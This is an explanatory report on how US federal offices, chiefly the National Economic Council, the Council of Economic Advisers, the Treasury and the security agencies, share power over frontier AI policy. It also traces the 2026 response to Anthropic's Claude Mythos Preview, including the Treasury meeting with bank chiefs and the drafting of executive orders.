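# Who Decides US Frontier AI Policy: Economic Advisers, Security Agencies and the White House

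## Which federal offices have a say over frontier AI, and what kind of power does each hold?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No single US government office is in charge of them. Congress has not required developers to get permission before releasing one, and it has not created a regulator for them. Policy comes from more than a dozen offices in the executive branch. Some are White House staffs of a few dozen people who give advice, and others are departments with many thousands of employees, whose main legal powers predate the technology.

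Several of these offices, including the National Economic Council and the Treasury, exist to look after the economy. Others, such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, exist to protect the country from attack. The two groups overlap. For example, the bureau that restricts exports on national security grounds is part of the Commerce Department. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has also led the White House's AI task force since October 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and now also runs discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

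Statutes and most presidential orders are public, so anyone can check what each office is allowed to do. Finding out who persuades the president is much harder, because most accounts come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Statutes, executive orders and memoranda

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over the president's veto. It can bind companies and citizens directly, and it normally stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

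An executive order is a signed, published directive from the president to federal agencies. It rests on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute, so the president can use one to tell the Commerce Department how to apply an existing power, but not to create a new power over private companies. A presidential memorandum is less formal but works in much the same way. It has no executive order number, and the president does not always have to publish it. Trump's White House calls a memorandum addressed to the national security agencies a national security presidential memorandum (NSPM), and some NSPMs are classified.

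The closing clauses of Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, show the limits of what an executive order can do. Nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency," according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a copy of the US Code's section defining AI with related orders printed beneath it. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law and with money that Congress has already provided, and nobody can sue the government for failing to follow it. Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits ends with the same boilerplate clauses. A White House adviser who wins an argument over the text of an order therefore still needs a department with the legal authority to carry it out. That authority stays with the head of the department, though the president can usually fire one who refuses to cooperate.

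### Advising, coordinating and acting under a statute

An adviser's power comes from access to the president, who may take the advice or ignore it. The chief of staff has a large influence over who gets that access. Stephen Miller succeeded Susie Wiles as chief of staff after the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Xinhua's *U.S. National Economic Council director denies report he's leaving White House* (2026).

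A coordinating office cannot overrule a department, but it can still influence policy. It calls the meetings, collects comments from the agencies, and tries to settle their disagreements before they reach the president. It can also decide which options go into the president's briefing and how long the agencies have to object. A department that joins the process late may find the main choices already made.

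Statutory authority is power that an act of Congress gives to a named office. An official who has it can take actions with legal force outside the White House, such as refusing an export license or freezing a company's assets, and the company must comply or go to court.

The wording of an order often shows which of these roles the president has given to whom. In Executive Order 14179, issued in January 2025, Trump told three officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days: the assistant to the president for science and technology, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. They were to work "in coordination with" several others, including the assistant to the president for economic policy, who directs the National Economic Council. The order therefore gave the national security adviser a drafting role and the top economic adviser a consulting one. These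 are only formal duties, and an official who is consulted can still shape a text heavily if the president trusts them.

### The economic offices

President Clinton created the National Economic Council (NEC) by Executive Order 12835 in January 1993 to coordinate economic policy across the government. No statute requires the council, so a president could abolish it by executive order, and the Senate does not vote on its director. The director, Kevin Hassett, may leave soon. In mid-November 2026, Semafor reported that he would leave within weeks, citing three people familiar with the plans, according to The Straits Times' *Kevin Hassett expected to leave Trump administration, report says* (2026). Hassett told CNBC that this was "not true," according to Xinhua, and he still had the title in a November 29 interview, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

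The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) has a firmer legal footing and a narrower role. Congress established it in the Employment Act of 1946 to offer the president "objective economic advice," in the words of the White House's *Council of Economic Advisers*. It has a staff of about 35. The Senate confirmed its chairman, Christopher Phelan, on August 7, 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Much of its daily work has little to do with AI. In October 2026, for example, Phelan was explaining to reporters why the Federal Reserve might stop raising interest rates, according to International Business Times' *White House Economists Believes Fed Rate Hikes May Be Over for 2026* (2026). Comparing the two councils suggests that a founding statute is a poor guide to influence, because the CEA gives advice while the council that a president created by order runs the meetings.

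The Treasury has legal powers, though Congress designed none of them for AI models. It administers financial sanctions and chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies. A Treasury bureau also supervises national banks, which gives the department a direct interest in new ways of breaking into bank software. The Treasury secretary, currently Scott Bessent, has been a member of the National Security Council by law since 2017, a formal place in security debates that the NEC director does not have by statute.

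The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is one of the two parts of the Commerce Department that matter most for frontier AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, and tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. It is also small. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

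The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on commercial and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a company to get a license before sending a controlled item abroad, and it can punish violations. BIS gives the Commerce Department the power to compel companies, while the department's technical knowledge of the models sits in a separate office.

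### The science, budget and security offices

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and coordinates research policy among the agencies, but it does not regulate companies. Its director, Michael Kratsios, has been one of the administration's main public voices on AI. Trump's AI orders mention the office repeatedly. The July 2025 order on AI exports, for example, required the Commerce secretary to consult the OSTP director when setting up the program and when choosing among proposals.

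The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more leverage over the rest of the government than any other White House office, because it assembles the president's budget and reviews major regulations. It can also issue memoranda that federal agencies must follow. Two of these, from 2024, set rules for how agencies use and buy AI, and Trump's Executive Order 14179 gave the OMB director 60 days to revise them. OMB has indirect authority over AI companies through its influence on what the government buys from them.

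Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the president on coordinating domestic, foreign and military policy. The president chairs it. Its staff, led by the national security adviser, does roughly for security policy what the NEC does for economic policy. When an issue moves from one staff to the other, the participants change.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the newest White House office in this section. Congress created it in the annual defense act that became law on January 1, 2021, over Trump's veto. The director is the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity policy, coordinates its execution and reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets, but does not command their operations. The same act contains the definition of AI that Trump adopted in Executive Order 14179. It covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations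 or decisions" toward goals that people have set. This includes spam filters as well as frontier models, and the definition has no separate category for the most capable systems.

Outside the White House, the Pentagon is both a customer and a security agency. It decides the terms of its own contracts, and a company that rejects them can face consequences beyond losing the contract. The administration labeled Anthropic a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Anthropic was challenging that label in court in May 2026, as Goldman reported. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's national security systems, such as classified and military networks. Its staff know how to find and exploit software flaws because that is a large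 part of their work.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Civilian agencies must obey the department's emergency instructions to fix security flaws, while private operators mostly receive advice.

The director of national intelligence (DNI) oversees the intelligence agencies and sets their priorities under a law Congress passed in 2004, after the September 11 attacks. That role includes no power over AI developers. Clayton's task force gives the director a coordinating position that comes from the president.

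The table below lists each office's formal position. Most of the confirmation dates come from the Senate Republican Leader's *President Trump's Senate-Confirmed Civilian Nominations*, but someone confirmed in 2025 may have left since. For example, the Senate confirmed Tulsi Gabbard as director of national intelligence in February 2025, but by July 2026 Bill Pulte was acting director, and the Senate then confirmed Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*).

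| Office | Founding act or order | Head, with latest dated record | Does the Senate confirm the head? | What it can order on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Economic Council | Executive Order 12835, 1993 | Kevin Hassett (in office November 2026) | No | Nothing; it coordinates economic policy |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Employment Act of 1946 | Christopher Phelan (in office October 2026) | Yes | Nothing; it advises |
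| National Security Council | National Security Act of 1947 | The president; the national security adviser runs the staff | No | Nothing; the president decides |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Act of 1976 | Michael Kratsios (in office February 2026) | Yes | Nothing that binds companies |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Defense authorization act for 2021 | Sean Cairncross (confirmed August 2025) | Yes | No operations; it reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets |
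| Office of Management and Budget | Budget act of 1921; reorganization of 1970 | Russell Vought (confirmed February 2025) | Yes | Memoranda that bind federal agencies |
| Treasury | Act of 1789 | Scott Bessent (in office November 2026) | Yes | Sanctions and asset freezes, under emergencies the president declares |
| Commerce | Acts of 1903 and 1913 | Howard Lutnick (confirmed February 2025) | Yes | Export rules, through BIS |
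| CAISI (in Commerce) | No statute of its own; the department set it up in 2023 under another name | Chris Fall (in office May 2026) | No | Nothing; developers agree to testing |
| BIS (in Commerce) | Present powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Jeffrey Kessler (confirmed March 2025) | Yes | License requirements and penalties for exports |
| Defense | National Security Act of 1947 and its 1949 amendments | Pete Hegseth (confirmed January 2025) | Yes | Terms of its contracts; exclusion of risky suppliers |
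| NSA (in Defense) | Presidential memorandum, 1952 | Director, a senior military officer | Yes | Security directives for national security systems |
| Homeland Security | Homeland Security Act of 2002 | Secretary of homeland security | Yes | Cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies |
| CISA (in Homeland Security) | Act of 2018 | Director of CISA | Yes | Carries out those directives; mostly advises companies |
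| Director of national intelligence | Intelligence reform act of 2004 | Jay Clayton (in office October 2026) | Yes | Priorities and budget guidance for intelligence agencies |

No statute specifically gives any office in the table the power to approve or block the release of an AI model. An official who wants to stop a release has to persuade the company or stretch a power that Congress granted for another purpose.

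### Federal AI policy from October 2023 to April 2026

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government. The administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST to evaluate frontier systems.

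Trump revoked Biden's order, along with many others, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, whose stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." In it he told agencies to identify anything they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of that policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind it. The speed of the reversal shows the weakness of policy made by executive order. Congress had not written the reporting requirement into law, so Trump could remove it without a vote in Congress.

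In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety." The institute had less standing than before, but it continued to test models by agreement with their developers. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left shortly after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic.

In July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan that Trump had asked for in January. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. On July 23 Trump also signed three orders on AI. One dealt with what the White House called "woke AI" in the federal government. The other two aimed mainly to build up the AI industry and gave much of the work to the Commerce secretary. Under the order on data centers, Commerce was to offer financial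 support to large projects, including those with at least $500 million of committed investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. Under the order on exports, it was to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad.

Until the spring of 2026, the White House's public agenda for AI was mostly about growth, and its best-known AI official, David Sacks, opposed heavy regulation. The administration's own list of AI orders also suggests this focus. None of its ten entries for 2025, on subjects from school education to pediatric cancer, has the word "security" in its title. The word does appear in the title of the next entry, the order of June 2, 2026. Titles are a crude measure, though, and the Action Plan did have a pillar partly about security.

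### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them.

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. The most valuable vulnerabilities are those the makers don't know about, because no fix exists yet. Finding them used to take scarce experts a lot of time. A model that can do this work cheaply helps both defenders, who can search their own code and fix what they find, and attackers, who can search the same code for ways to break in.

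Attackers have an advantage in timing. They need only one unpatched machine, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get it installed on every affected machine, which can take months in a hospital or a power company. Restricting a model's release gives defenders a head start, but only until a rival developer builds a comparable model or someone steals a copy of the original.

Anthropic's model became a matter for the White House, instead of staying with the research and standards offices, partly because the same widely used programs run on federal networks, in banks and in utilities. A single model therefore involved the responsibilities of CISA, the NSA, the Treasury and the national cyber director all at once. The decision to hold the model back had also been Anthropic's own. A competitor with a similar model could have chosen otherwise, and no federal office had a statute written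 for that situation.

The administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, only days after he became director of CAISI, the office with the most relevant expertise. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department in Trump's first term, took over at the end of April. In early May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release.

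By May 6 the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group of officials and companies on how to evaluate frontier models before release, according to several news reports that Goldman summarized. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called it "a 180" for an administration that had opposed regulation. The concern was now attacks on computer systems, with much less said about ethics or existential danger than under Biden. Some security specialists doubted that testing alone would achieve much. Rob van der Veer of the Software Improvement Group, a technology consultancy, argued that models will stay fragile however much anyone tests them, so engineers should design the systems around them to survive a failure.

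Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council rather than a security agency, confirmed on Fox Business that morning that an order was under study.

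## What do the president's economic advisers do in AI policy?

Hassett had no legal authority over AI models when he discussed the possible order on television. The president's economic officials influence AI policy less formally, by talking to the president and the chief of staff, calling meetings, writing or commenting on drafts, dealing with companies and members of Congress, and speaking for the administration in public. Access to the president also tends to bring access to information, because a company with a problem will call the official it thinks can reach the president, and that official then knows something that colleagues don't.

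Few of these officials are economists. Hassett has a doctorate in economics, but his deputy Ryan Baasch is a litigator, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used to manage a hedge fund, and David Sacks, the president's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, is a venture capitalist.

### The economic adviser's place in the orders

The economic adviser had a consulting role in the AI Action Plan, as did the domestic policy adviser and the budget director. The Treasury and Commerce secretaries had no guaranteed part because the science adviser and the national security adviser chose which departments to include, according to the text of Executive Order 14179 in Counsel Stack. The order's section on undoing Biden's AI policies does not mention the economic adviser.

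Trump gave the economic adviser another consulting role in December 2025, in an order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. According to ML Strategies, a government relations firm, the task force must periodically consult several White House advisers, including the assistant to the president for economic policy. The NEC can therefore suggest which laws to challenge, but the Justice Department decides whom to sue.

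The NEC had a similar position under President Biden. Biden's 2023 order created a White House AI Council, which the deputy chief of staff for policy chaired and the NEC director joined as one of more than two dozen members. The NEC had a larger part in AI infrastructure. In September 2024 it became one of three White House offices leading a task force on data centers. Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure the following January, and Trump revoked it six months later.

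### Hassett and Baasch at the National Economic Council

Hassett worked as an economist at the Federal Reserve and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and chaired the Council of Economic Advisers in Trump's first term. In spring 2026 his most visible role in AI policy was commenting on it publicly. On April 10 he told Fox News that the government was taking every step to keep people safe from Anthropic's new model. These steps included "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" until officials had "figured everything out," according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

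Hassett made the restricted release sound like an arrangement with the government, while Bloomberg's reporters attributed it to Anthropic's own caution. Both could be partly right, since a company can choose a limited release and also assure officials that it won't widen access without talking to them first. But a viewer who heard only Hassett might have thought that the government already had a way to restrict model releases.

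Advisers can also use television to test an idea before the departments have agreed on it. In May, Hassett compared AI models to new drugs that need federal approval, and the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Baasch does less public work. As deputy director of the NEC, he covers AI regulation, commercial space and telecommunications, according to The Capitol Forum's *Ryan Baasch*, a speaker biography. He clerked for federal appeals judge Karen LeCraft Henderson and spent five years at a large law firm. He then joined the Texas attorney general's office, where he handled appeals on free speech and technology and supervised the civil lawsuits the office brought.

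At the White House, Baasch has worked on preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one, so Congress could replace the states' AI rules with a national standard or forbid them without replacing them. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Baasch worked with Sacks and another AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, to influence AI policy in Congress and push for preemption. By June 2026, when Sacks was no longer involved day to day and Krishnan was about to leave, Axios described Baasch as the person carrying on their work inside the White House. It did not identify its source for this.

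Congress had already rejected a ban on state AI regulation twice. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending law, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Congress later declined to put a similar ban in the defense authorization bill.

Trump then signed the December 2025 order, defending it mostly on economic grounds. He said companies want to build in the United States but would give up if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states," Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. He also said that either America or China would win the AI race. Populists in his movement disagreed with the approach and sent the White House two alternative drafts in the final week, without success.

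The order could not override any state law by itself. It started a series of steps by federal agencies, including possible lawsuits, new guidance and conditions on federal funding, according to *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Baker Botts. Attorney General Pam Bondi established the task force on January 9, 2026, but it had not sued any state when the firm published its analysis.

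On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress again, this time with a four-page legislative framework. The framework would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while letting states enforce fraud laws, protect children and consumers, and make their own zoning decisions, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. It created no immediate obligations for companies (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). NEC staff can help write a bill and look for votes, but Congress has to pass it.

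### The Council of Economic Advisers on growth and China

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a long paper on the economics of AI. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. The CEA asked whether AI could cause a second divergence, and compared countries by how much they invest in AI, how well their models perform and how widely people use them. It ranked the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third.

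The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) collected outside estimates of how much AI could raise GDP. Economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain at 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. Goldman Sachs expected 7 percent worldwide over ten years, and the estimate in a Bank for International Settlements paper was 20 to 45 percent for the United States. For comparison, the CEA cited an estimate that the information technology revolution had raised American GDP by about 14 percent. It also cited economist Robin Hanson's estimate that growth would be at least 45 percent a year if AI could do every human task. That is an annual rate, so it isn't comparable with the other figures.

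The CEA calculated that AI-related investment had raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and suggested that this seemed to rule out the lowest estimates. That inference is weak because Acemoglu was estimating the gain after a decade. The 1.3 percent comes from six months of spending on things like data centers and equipment, before any improvement in productivity, as the CEA noted. Such spending can fall once companies have built what they need.

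The paper also contains much of the evidence behind the administration's claim to be ahead of China. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion for Chinese ones. These figures exclude government money, and the paper cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the underlying dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the global total. The American lead in model quality was much smaller. According to a Microsoft estimate in the paper, the best models from seven countries, including China, were all within 11 months of the American frontier.

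The CEA called the evidence on AI's effect on jobs mixed. One study had found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as coding, while others found no link between exposure and unemployment. The CEA suggested that cheaper work could increase overall demand for workers, as long as the savings lead to lower prices and customers buy enough extra in response.

In April the White House reused most of the January paper's argument and numbers in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report. In both versions the CEA mostly set aside AI that could do everything a human can, because it would change the economy too much for ordinary analysis. In the January paper, the CEA also described the best AI agents as unable to complete substantive projects alone. Three months later Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview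 had, without human help, found a way to read information held in several web browsers. Officials could not use the CEA's figures on growth and investment to decide who should have access to a model like that.

### The bank meeting of April 7, 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on Tuesday, April 7, 2026. The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury in Washington. They called the meeting at short notice, but many of the bankers were already in the city for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, the big banks' lobbying group.

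Bloomberg broke the story on April 9, citing anonymous sources who said five chief executives were summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, whose bank was already among the companies with early access to the model, could not attend. Regulators classify all the banks on the list as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the wider financial system.

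Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking steps to defend their systems. The accounts describe a warning and mention no new rules or orders. Anthropic had already told senior officials and major companies what the model could do before releasing it, according to a source in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report. The government therefore learned of the danger at least partly from the company that built the model.

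The administration soon confirmed the basic facts. Hassett told Fox News that Bessent had brought the bankers to the Treasury and gone through the cyber risks with them and Powell. A Treasury spokesperson said that Bessent had convened the meeting to start a coordinated approach to AI and that the department would lead more such meetings, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. The spokesperson also mentioned an existing White House-led task force of several agencies, including the Treasury. Reports about the guest list and the officials' motives still rely on anonymous sources.

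Powell's presence mattered because the Federal Reserve is independent of the White House and employs examiners who know the banks well. Some of Bloomberg's sources took it as a sign that the officials were worried about the financial system rather than continuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. That quarrel was still going on that week, when a federal appeals court refused, for the time being, to suspend the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a supply-chain risk.

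Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model by calling the meeting. The Treasury was still seeking access the following week so that it could look for weaknesses, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*. The Federal Reserve had no access for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), while other institutions started fixing their systems.

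### Why financial stability brought in the Treasury

The Treasury became interested in AI security because it is responsible for the financial system. The Treasury secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators that Congress created in 2010 to watch for threats to the whole system. The department also leads federal efforts to protect financial infrastructure. Its January 2025 risk plan for the sector already listed AI, software supply chains and concentration among cloud providers as top risks, according to CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks*.

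Many banks use the same cloud companies, operating systems and payment networks, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one of these could hit many banks at once. If several banks then cannot send payments, other banks and businesses expecting the money run short, even if nobody has attacked them. Regulators make banks hold some capital to cover losses from cyberattacks, but this capital can't get a payment system running again.

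Bessent sought a larger role in AI policy after banks warned that advanced models could threaten the Federal Reserve's payment systems, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). Fedwire, one of these systems, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. The Treasury moves its own money the same way. Private alternatives exist but could not handle all the traffic. Banks had been working with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve on backups for years, and Mythos made the problem more urgent.

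This explains why an economic department had a strong reason to act, but doesn't by itself show that the Treasury was the best department to do it. Electricity, hospitals and communications also depend on vulnerable software, and other agencies are responsible for them. Unnamed sources told Axios that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his White House allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokesperson told Axios that the two men were working closely together.

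### Bessent's access to companies and the White House

Bessent worked for investor George Soros and later ran his own hedge fund, Key Square. By June 2026, Mueller reported, he was calling himself "one of the point people on our AI policy." Mueller credited him with steering the administration away from a hands-off approach and helping to shape the June order, which gave the Treasury a new cybersecurity role.

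Bessent's relations with companies were part of the reason. Axios reported that he was Amazon's point of contact for its concerns about safety problems at Anthropic, although he did not oversee any AI testing. One unnamed source told Axios that businesses and infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober actor." Another contrasted him with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been openly hostile to Anthropic. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, so it had reason to prefer talking to the Treasury.

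Axios reported that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, also took Bessent's concerns about the banks seriously and helped restore communication with Anthropic, although she did not usually deal with AI. The Treasury's influence depends partly on who holds such jobs, and Wiles's successor may not give its concerns the same weight.

Bessent spoke bluntly about the danger in public. Asked on Fox News in May whether Americans should worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, he replied, "You should," according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*. Penley (2026) reported that he saw a "step change" in the power of one model over the previous month and expected other companies to catch up.

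Members of Congress came to treat Bessent as someone who should answer for AI policy. A June 3 letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website asked him about cybersecurity in the financial sector and cited news coverage of Mythos. When he testified before the House Financial Services Committee in September, both Democrats and Republicans raised their anxieties about AI, according to *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026).

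### The departures of Sacks and Krishnan

Sacks gave up his White House post less than two weeks before the bank meeting. He has a law degree but made his career as a technology executive and investor, and he had become Silicon Valley's main advocate in the White House, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026).

Sacks had served as a special government employee, a temporary position that the law limits to 130 days of work in any 365-day period. Special government employees face looser ethics rules than regular employees, and private companies may pay them while they serve, according to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) published. Critics had asked how Sacks could still be in the job after more than a year. He did not serve his 130 days consecutively, according to The Daily Signal.

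On March 26, 2026, Sacks said that his time was up and that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He lost his daily role in the White House but kept a formal way to advise the president. According to Reuters, he could make recommendations on technology beyond AI in the new role. The council can recommend policies but cannot carry them out. The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies have a large stake in the policies the council recommends.

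Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen's investment firm, helped arrange the government's early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. On June 6 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He planned to set up an outside institution to influence AI policy, and Bloomberg reported that he would remain an adviser, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*.

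The two departures removed the White House's best-known advocates of light regulation from its daily work just as officials were deciding how to respond to Mythos. This gave Bessent more room to influence the response, but Baasch, still at the NEC, and Sacks, still advising the president, could continue to argue for light regulation.

### Where the economic arguments conflict

These officials mainly argue that the United States must stay ahead of China, that approval rules are costly, and that the banks must be safe. The first two arguments usually support each other, because companies that have to wait for permission earn less and release products later, which gives Chinese rivals time to catch up. The CEA cited an estimate that China's best models were less than 11 months behind, which would make this a serious concern. But a developer can keep training its next model while the government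 examines the last one, so a three-month review would not necessarily shorten the lead by three months.

Trump's complaint about 50 approvals is a reason to prefer one national rule over many state ones, but it doesn't settle how strict the national rule should be. Someone who accepts it could favor a federal license, a voluntary test or no rule at all.

Protecting banks is a reason for more caution, since each week before a model's wide release gives them time to fix their software. In June, Bessent called the balance between innovation and safety "a very difficult calculus." He wanted both, and said the aim was to keep the US lead over China.

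The Treasury faced a similar conflict in its work with banks. In March it started a series of meetings to help financial firms adopt AI by reviewing federal regulation, as ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC, Treasury Department launch effort to support financial sector AI adoption* (2026) reported. One meeting, on "value generation and efficiency," took place on April 7, the day Bessent warned the bank chiefs about Mythos, according to the Treasury Department's *AI Innovation Series* (2026).

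At the next session, on April 27, participants stressed that they needed AI tools to defend against AI-assisted attacks. They also complained that suppliers may start using AI without telling the banks that depend on them, according to the Treasury Department. In May, firms asked that rules for AI be no stricter than those for human employees. Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks, told them that newly revised guidance on managing the risks of models was not meant to cover generative AI or AI agents, according to the Treasury Department's summary.

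This approach has some merit because banks that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to find flaws in their own systems, and regulators would slow them further by demanding paperwork for every new security tool. But faster adoption gives attackers more systems to target and makes banks more dependent on a few AI suppliers.

By October Bessent was urging the AI companies to restrain themselves, but he also told Axios that "we cannot lose our lead" to the Chinese, because the United States would then lose leverage in negotiations with Beijing. Asked about company leaders who wanted to slow the development of frontier models, he said, "They should slow down," according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Slowing down alone is hard for a company because its competitors can take its customers. Bessent's answer left the decision to the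 companies, so the government did not have to choose between speed and safety.

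## How is an executive order drafted and cleared?

Bessent could tell AI companies to slow down without asking anyone, but he needed the president's signature to give instructions to the Pentagon or the Commerce Department. Before the president signs, other offices with a stake in the text usually have to comment on and approve it, a process officials call interagency clearance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) runs this process for executive orders. Directives to the national security agencies usually go through the committees of the National Security Council (NSC), where some of the economic offices have no regular seat.

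### The rule from 1962

President Kennedy set the procedure in an executive order he signed on June 19, 1962, and later presidents have amended it only slightly. Under the Office of the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 11030* (1962), the agency that wants an order sends a draft to the OMB director, with a letter explaining the draft's purpose, background and effect, and how it relates to existing laws and orders. If the director approves, the draft goes to the attorney general, who considers its "form and legality." The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the government's official documents, then checks the draft for style and typing errors and sends it to the president. In urgent cases the attorney general can send the draft straight to the president.

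The OMB director or the attorney general can disapprove a draft, but it can still go to the president with a statement of the reasons for disapproval. The president can also change or waive the procedure, since no statute requires it.

Franklin Roosevelt set up the core of this system in 1933, according to *Central Clearance as Presidential Management* (2020) by Andrew Rudalevige, a Bowdoin College political scientist who has spent years in OMB's archives. Kennedy added the explanatory letter because the budget office complained that agencies were sending it too little information. Most of the later changes were minor. In 2006, for example, George W. Bush dropped the requirement that drafts be typewritten. The latest amendment listed in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* dates from December 2014, when President Obama gave the job of preparing certain technical trade proclamations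 to the US Trade Representative instead of OMB.

### Who proposes an order and what OMB does with it

Rudalevige found that more than 60 percent of executive orders start in the agencies. The rest start in the president's staff offices, such as the NEC. An agency may want an order because it needs other agencies to cooperate or because it wants the president's backing for something it could already do.

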